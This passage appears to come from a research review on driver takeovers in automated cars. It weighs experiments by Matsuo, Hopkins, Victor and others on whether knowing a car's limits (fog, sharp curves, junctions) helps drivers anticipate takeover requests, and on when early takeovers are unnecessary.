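Being ready for a particular manoeuvre seems to save little time by itself. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) showed 45 people videos filmed from a moving car. A cue told them that they would have to change either lane or speed, and in some cases specified which. People responded about 40 milliseconds sooner when the cue specified which. A car at 80 km/h travels less than a metre in that time. The advantage shrank when a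 word puzzle interrupted them. Because the cue was itself the takeover request, the experiment measured the benefit of preparing for a manoeuvre, not of anticipating the request. If anticipating a request helps much, it is probably because the driver has already looked up and assessed the traffic.

### Fourteen drives through fog and curves

Matsuo and colleagues withheld a takeover request to test whether drivers would anticipate the need to take over. The limits of their simulated Level 3 car were visibility under 40 metres and curves with a radius under 230 metres. The 45 participants were 22 to 28 years old and had never used an automated driving system. All had read a manual that gave the figures for both limits and listed others that did not occur in the experiment, such as icy roads and tunnels.

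The researchers divided them at random into three groups of 15, which differed in what they heard when the car requested a takeover:

- One group heard only "Take over!", repeated once.
- One group also heard the cause, as in "Thick fog, take over!"
- One group heard the cause and later a reason. Five seconds after the driver had switched the automation back on, a recorded voice explained that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles in fog when visibility is under 40 metres, or in curves with a radius under 230 metres.

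The reason came late so that it would not distract drivers during the takeover. It lasted ten seconds, and by then these drivers had been in control for about 35 seconds on average.

Everyone completed the same 14 drives in the same order.

| Drives | Fog | Road | Takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 9 | Thin | Sharp curve | Yes, because of the curve |
| 2, 4, 8 | Thin | Slight curve | No |
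| 3, 5, 7 | Thick | Slight curve | Yes, because of the fog |
| 10 | None | Sharp curve | Yes |
| 11 | Thick | Straight | Yes |
| 12 | None | Slight curve | No |
| 13 | Thin | Straight | No |
| 14 | None | Sharp curve | Withheld |

The first nine drives are deliberately confusing. On the first, a driver who hears only "Take over!" sees both fog and a curve and cannot tell which caused the request. The second drive offers a clue, because thin fog and a slight curve produce no request. A careful driver could work out both limits by comparing the drives, but would have to keep track of the thickness of the fog and the curvature shown on road signs.

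On the last drive, the automation reached a curve with a radius of 150 metres and switched off without a takeover request. A driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. The average takeover time in Liang and colleagues' review was 2.65 seconds, so a driver taken by surprise would often be too late.

Researchers can test whether drivers anticipate the need to take over by withholding the request. A request prompts all drivers to act, whether or not they expected it. Without one, a driver who takes control before the automation switches off must have judged from the road that something was wrong. Researchers call this a proactive takeover.

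| | No cause | Cause | Cause and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on a test of the limits (out of 13) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Proactive takeovers on the last drive | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Collisions on the last drive | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The drivers who heard reasons took over significantly earlier than those who heard no cause. They also took over earlier than those who heard only the cause, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. Collisions were significantly associated with group, but only just (p = 0.044). The extra speech did not raise drivers' ratings of their workload.

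An earlier experiment gave a similar result. In *Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 20 drivers, comparing takeover requests that gave no cause with requests that gave both the cause and the reason. The median score was 8 without this information and 13 with it, and most drivers who had heard the reasons took over proactively. Both experiments came from the same laboratory and used the same 14 drives, so an independent test would add more confidence.

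### How much of this was anticipation

The group that heard only the cause is evidence against the idea that knowing a car's limits helps drivers anticipate takeover requests. These drivers scored 12 out of 13 on the test, almost as well as the group that also heard reasons, but only five of them took over proactively, barely more than in the group that heard no cause and knew much less.

Across all 45 drivers, higher scores went with earlier takeovers, but the correlation was only 0.35, so scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in the order in which drivers took over. Part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the groups, since the drivers who heard reasons had both the highest scores and the earliest takeovers. Drivers also took the test after the last drive, by which time they might have learned from a crash or a narrow escape at a sharp curve.

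Eight of the 13 test questions described conditions the automation could not handle, so a person who answered "no" to everything would have scored 8. The group that heard no cause for the requests had a median score of 9, so many of its members had apparently not learned the limits, even though they had read them in the manual and then experienced eight takeover requests.

The timing of the takeovers also casts doubt on whether drivers would act before a request. The car normally made its request ten seconds before the limit. On the last drive, drivers took over an average of 0.05 seconds before the switch-off, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds. A takeover ten seconds before the switch-off would be more than four standard deviations from that average, so even the proactive drivers almost certainly acted after the request was due. Some may have expected the request and acted when it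 did not come. Others may have seen a bend that looked too sharp for their speed. Either response is valuable when the car gives no warning, but neither shows that drivers would put down a phone before a signal sounds.

Researchers could check what drivers expect by stopping the simulation just before a request is due and asking them what the car is about to do. They could also watch for the signs of preparation that the Toronto researchers used, such as a hand moving towards the wheel.

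It is also unclear which part of the spoken reason helped. The spoken reason explained what the car had trouble recognising, but it also repeated the thresholds of 40 and 230 metres. Drivers in this group heard a threshold after each of the eight requests, while the others had only read the figures once. A driver who remembered "230 metres" could compare it with the road sign without thinking about cameras. To separate the two effects, Matsuo and colleagues would need a fourth group that heard the thresholds without the explanation.

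The last drive also nearly repeated the tenth, with the same weather and a curve of the same radius, so drivers could succeed by remembering the scene. A limit they had read about but never encountered, such as a tunnel, would have been a harder test of their understanding.

Matsuo and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were young, all took the drives in the same order and had no other task to do. The experiment covered only two limits and lasted about two hours, so it does not show whether drivers could keep track of more or would remember the limits a month later. Since every group had the manual, it also does not show whether spoken reasons would work without one.

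### A junction that drivers could see coming

In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) gave drivers a secondary task and compared failures they could foresee with failures they could not. The 36 participants were 25 to 30 years old and had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Hopkins taught them the limits of both systems, quizzed them and corrected their mistakes. They then took a practice drive that included one failure of each kind.

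In the experiment, participants supervised a Level 2 car at 50 mph (80 km/h) on a country road with their hands off the wheel. They could play a word-matching game on a tablet, and they believed that each correct answer earned them 20 cents.

The foreseeable failure happened at a junction, where the lane keeping followed the painted edge line into a turning lane instead of going straight. Participants had learned that lane keeping may not work well where the markings change quickly, for example at junctions. A road sign 184 metres before the junction gave them about eight seconds' warning, and they could also see a street light and buildings. In the unforeseeable failure, the car veered right on a straight road for no visible reason.

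The results below come from drives without a display. Each driver also used one of two displays in an earlier or later drive, and each cell has one figure for each display group.

| Before the failure began | Junction | Straight road |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with their hands on the wheel | 21% and 47% | 6% and 0% |
| Drivers who had taken over | 5% and 18% | 0% and 0% |

On average, drivers touched the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner at the junction than on the straight road. They also used the tablet 36 per cent less in the 30 seconds beforehand. Many had evidently noticed the junction and expected trouble, even though they had a game to play. Yet only about one driver in nine took over before the car went wrong, and the average takeover time did not differ significantly between the two kinds of failure.

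Hopkins suggests that drivers waited because waiting was safe. They had experienced such a failure in the practice drive and knew that the car would not crash if they let it drift into the turning lane. This explanation is reasonable, and it means that waiting was not necessarily a mistake. But even when the car issued a takeover request six seconds before the junction, only 37 per cent of drivers took over before the failure began, although 95 per cent had their hands on the wheel in time. A continuous reliability display raised the share who took over before the failure to 94 per cent, but every fall in the displayed reliability was followed by a failure.

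*Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation* (DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez, 2020), a later paper by the Toronto researchers, reports a more favourable result. It analyses 18 drivers, perhaps the half of the original group who had not yet used a display. These drivers put their hands on the wheel 0.62 seconds sooner and took over 0.51 seconds sooner when the failure came from a known system limit than when it came from a malfunction. At 50 mph, a car travels about 11 metres in half a second. The drivers also spent more of their time looking at the road and less looking at the tablet before the foreseeable failure.

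Two details of the experiment make it more likely to show anticipation. Each participant drove the same road twice, once with a display and once without, so some could have remembered where the junction was. Hopkins had also designed a second foreseeable failure, at another junction, but left it out of most of the analysis because participants could not predict it and it unfolded differently from the other failures. Drivers who knew the rule about junctions could therefore still fail to see how it applied to a particular one.

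The thesis also contains some evidence on the fourth step, whether foresight makes the takeover safer. After allowing for the display and the type of failure, drivers who already had their hands on the wheel when a failure began turned it through a range 10.7 degrees smaller than drivers who did not. They also accelerated less sharply. Drivers who had already taken control did even better, but the comparison is unfair because they never experienced the failure.

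Hopkins did not assign drivers to prepare or not to prepare, so the more attentive drivers may also have been more skilful. All 36 had the same lessons, so the experiment does not show how much knowledge of the limits contributed. Drivers without that knowledge might also become more careful at a junction.

Comparing drivers who know the system's limits well with drivers who know them poorly would help show whether this knowledge lets them anticipate a takeover request. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* examined how the quality of drivers' mental models relates to their performance in edge cases, situations at the boundary of what the automation can handle. The Foundation considered it the first study of its kind. It is probably the earlier experiment that included a highly trained group and whose data the Foundation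 later added to its study of new owners. Training can also make drivers more attentive or more practised, so a link between the quality of their mental models and their performance does not show that they foresaw anything.

### Crashing into an obstacle in plain view

In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, 76 drivers supervised a very reliable car for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and 21 of the drivers crashed while looking at it. Reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.

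Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the obstacle but expects the car to deal with it, and discovers too late that it will not. In the four stages above, these drivers noticed the cue and were physically ready to act, but failed somewhere between those stages.

Expecting the car to brake is especially dangerous because, for a while, a car that is going to brake looks exactly like one that is not. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and its driver expects it to brake at 5 m/s². It would need to begin

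22.2² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 49 metres

before the obstacle. Until then, the driver has no reason to think that anything is wrong. If the car does not brake and the driver takes one second to respond, only 27 metres remain. Stopping in that distance requires about 9 m/s², which is close to the most that ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. A driver who had expected the failure could have started braking gently much earlier.

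These experiments show that a driver who has learned the limits and is watching the road will not always act in time. The instructions may still have helped some of the 55 drivers who did not crash while looking at the obstacle, but the crash rate alone does not show how many of them would have crashed without the instructions.

Experience may explain why Matsuo and colleagues had more success. After half an hour of faultless driving, people have strong reason to believe the car will cope, whatever an instructor told them beforehand. In Seppelt and Victor's terms, the instructions changed the drivers' general mental model, but the drive shaped their applied one. Matsuo's participants, by contrast, had received requests on eight of their 13 learning drives, including four at sharp curves, so they had good reason to expect another.

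Specific knowledge may also be more persuasive than a general warning. Hopkins reports that after a fatal Tesla crash in California in March 2018, photographs showed faded lane markings where the road divided, and other Tesla drivers filmed themselves trying to make their cars repeat the error. They succeeded, and each took over safely, because they knew what the car would do wrong and were waiting for it. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't give a success rate, since people whose attempts went badly might not have published their videos, but it shows how easily drivers can intervene when they expect the failure.

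Ordinary driving resembles Victor's experiments more than Matsuo's. If a car copes on hundreds of trips before it meets a particular limit, its driver has good reason to expect it to cope again. Nobody has shown that spoken reasons would overcome that expectation when takeover requests are rare.

### Drivers who are not looking

A Level 3 car is designed to let its driver do things like read a book, so the driver may see no cues. In Matsuo's earlier experiment, the researchers asked drivers to relax and look ahead. In the later one, drivers had no set task, so they could watch for the curve.

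Even a driver who looks up regularly may have little time to foresee a request, because the cue has to be visible before the car gives its own warning:

time to foresee the request = distance at which the cue is visible ÷ speed − warning time

In the earlier example of roadworks 400 metres ahead, this left the driver 14 seconds to anticipate the request at 60 km/h. At 130 km/h it would leave only about one second. A driver who looks up briefly every 30 seconds has a 47 per cent chance of looking up within the 14 seconds, but only a 4 per cent chance at the higher speed. A longer warning from the car leaves the driver less time to anticipate the request.

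Training might make drivers look up more often. Shaw and colleagues' trainees, who had learned to check, assess and take over, checked their mirrors about every 16 seconds on average while the car drove itself. Drivers who did this would catch many 14-second opportunities if they also looked at the road ahead. But a driver who looks up four times a minute gives up some of the freedom that Level 3 is supposed to offer.

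Some cues don't require a view of the road, so they suit a driver who is reading better than a cue like distant fog does. Hopkins describes a 2017 study by Dogan and colleagues in which drivers had learned the limits of a traffic-jam system, including its maximum speed. They watched the speedometer as the car approached that speed, but this didn't improve their takeovers, possibly because they had to look down at the dashboard. Navigation instructions could similarly alert drivers to an upcoming exit or tunnel.

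Drivers are supposed to watch the road at Level 2, but they may not. Hopkins cites the American investigation of a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016. A lorry crossing the road was clearly visible for ten seconds, but neither the driver nor the car did anything to avoid it. Investigators concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation and did not appear to understand its limits. Knowing the limits better might have persuaded him to watch the road, but it could not have helped him recognise a lorry he had not seen.

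Knowing the car's limits may still help once a takeover request has sounded. A driver who looks up from reading to see a clear road and a sharp bend can identify the cause more quickly if they know that the car cannot handle such bends. The driver then regains situation awareness faster, but has not anticipated the request. Telling the driver the cause as part of the request, as Matsuo and colleagues did, could achieve much the same even if the driver did not already know the limit.

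### Taking over when the car could have coped

A driver who expects too many requests will sometimes take over unnecessarily. The last drive in Matsuo's study had only one curve, and that curve required a takeover, so a driver who had become nervous about all curves would have passed as well as one who anticipated accurately.

The automation could handle all five of the learning drives that had no takeover request. If the drivers who heard reasons rarely took over in those drives, their success on the last drive would be much better evidence of understanding. Matsuo and colleagues do not report how often anyone did. The written test is reassuring, because at least half of this group got every question right, including those about thin fog and slight curves. But the questions gave the visibility and the radius in metres, and a driver on the road has to judge the fog by eye.

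When a car rarely exceeds its limits, many early takeovers will be unnecessary, even if the driver is fairly good at judging those limits. For example, a driver might meet 100 foggy stretches, ten of which are beyond the car's limit, and take over early in eight of those ten and in 18 of the other 90. Of these 26 early takeovers, 18, or 69 per cent, would be unnecessary. If only one stretch in 100 exceeded the limit, about 96 per cent of the same driver's early takeovers would be unnecessary.

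How much a needless takeover matters depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver who is already watching the road loses little by taking the wheel in thin fog, while missing a limit could be fatal. A Level 3 driver who is reading has to stop and then needs several seconds to regain steady control, so each needless takeover adds a small risk and makes the system less useful. A driver who always takes over at the first sign of fog also never learns that the car could have handled it.

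Researchers have seen such overcaution but have seldom made it the main subject of a study. DeGuzman and Donmez's video about 41 problem situations made viewers overcautious for a while. Hopkins came across the effect by accident in pilot tests. On some roads, the lane keeping steered jerkily round bends, and participants often took over because they reasonably but wrongly thought this meant it was about to fail.

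An unrequested takeover may also be unrelated to the car's limits. The Dutch driving assessors, for example, were mostly responding to other road users. Counting such takeovers as anticipation would exaggerate how well drivers understand the automation, so researchers need to ask drivers why they took over.

Practice may teach drivers to tell situations that require a takeover from those that don't. Matsuo and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ebnali and others in which people who had trained in a simulator were better at deciding whether a takeover was necessary. The learning drives in Matsuo's study offered similar practice, because drivers repeatedly saw what the car could handle in thin fog and on slight curves. Drivers get no such examples from a list of limits, or from a car that speaks only when they need to take over.
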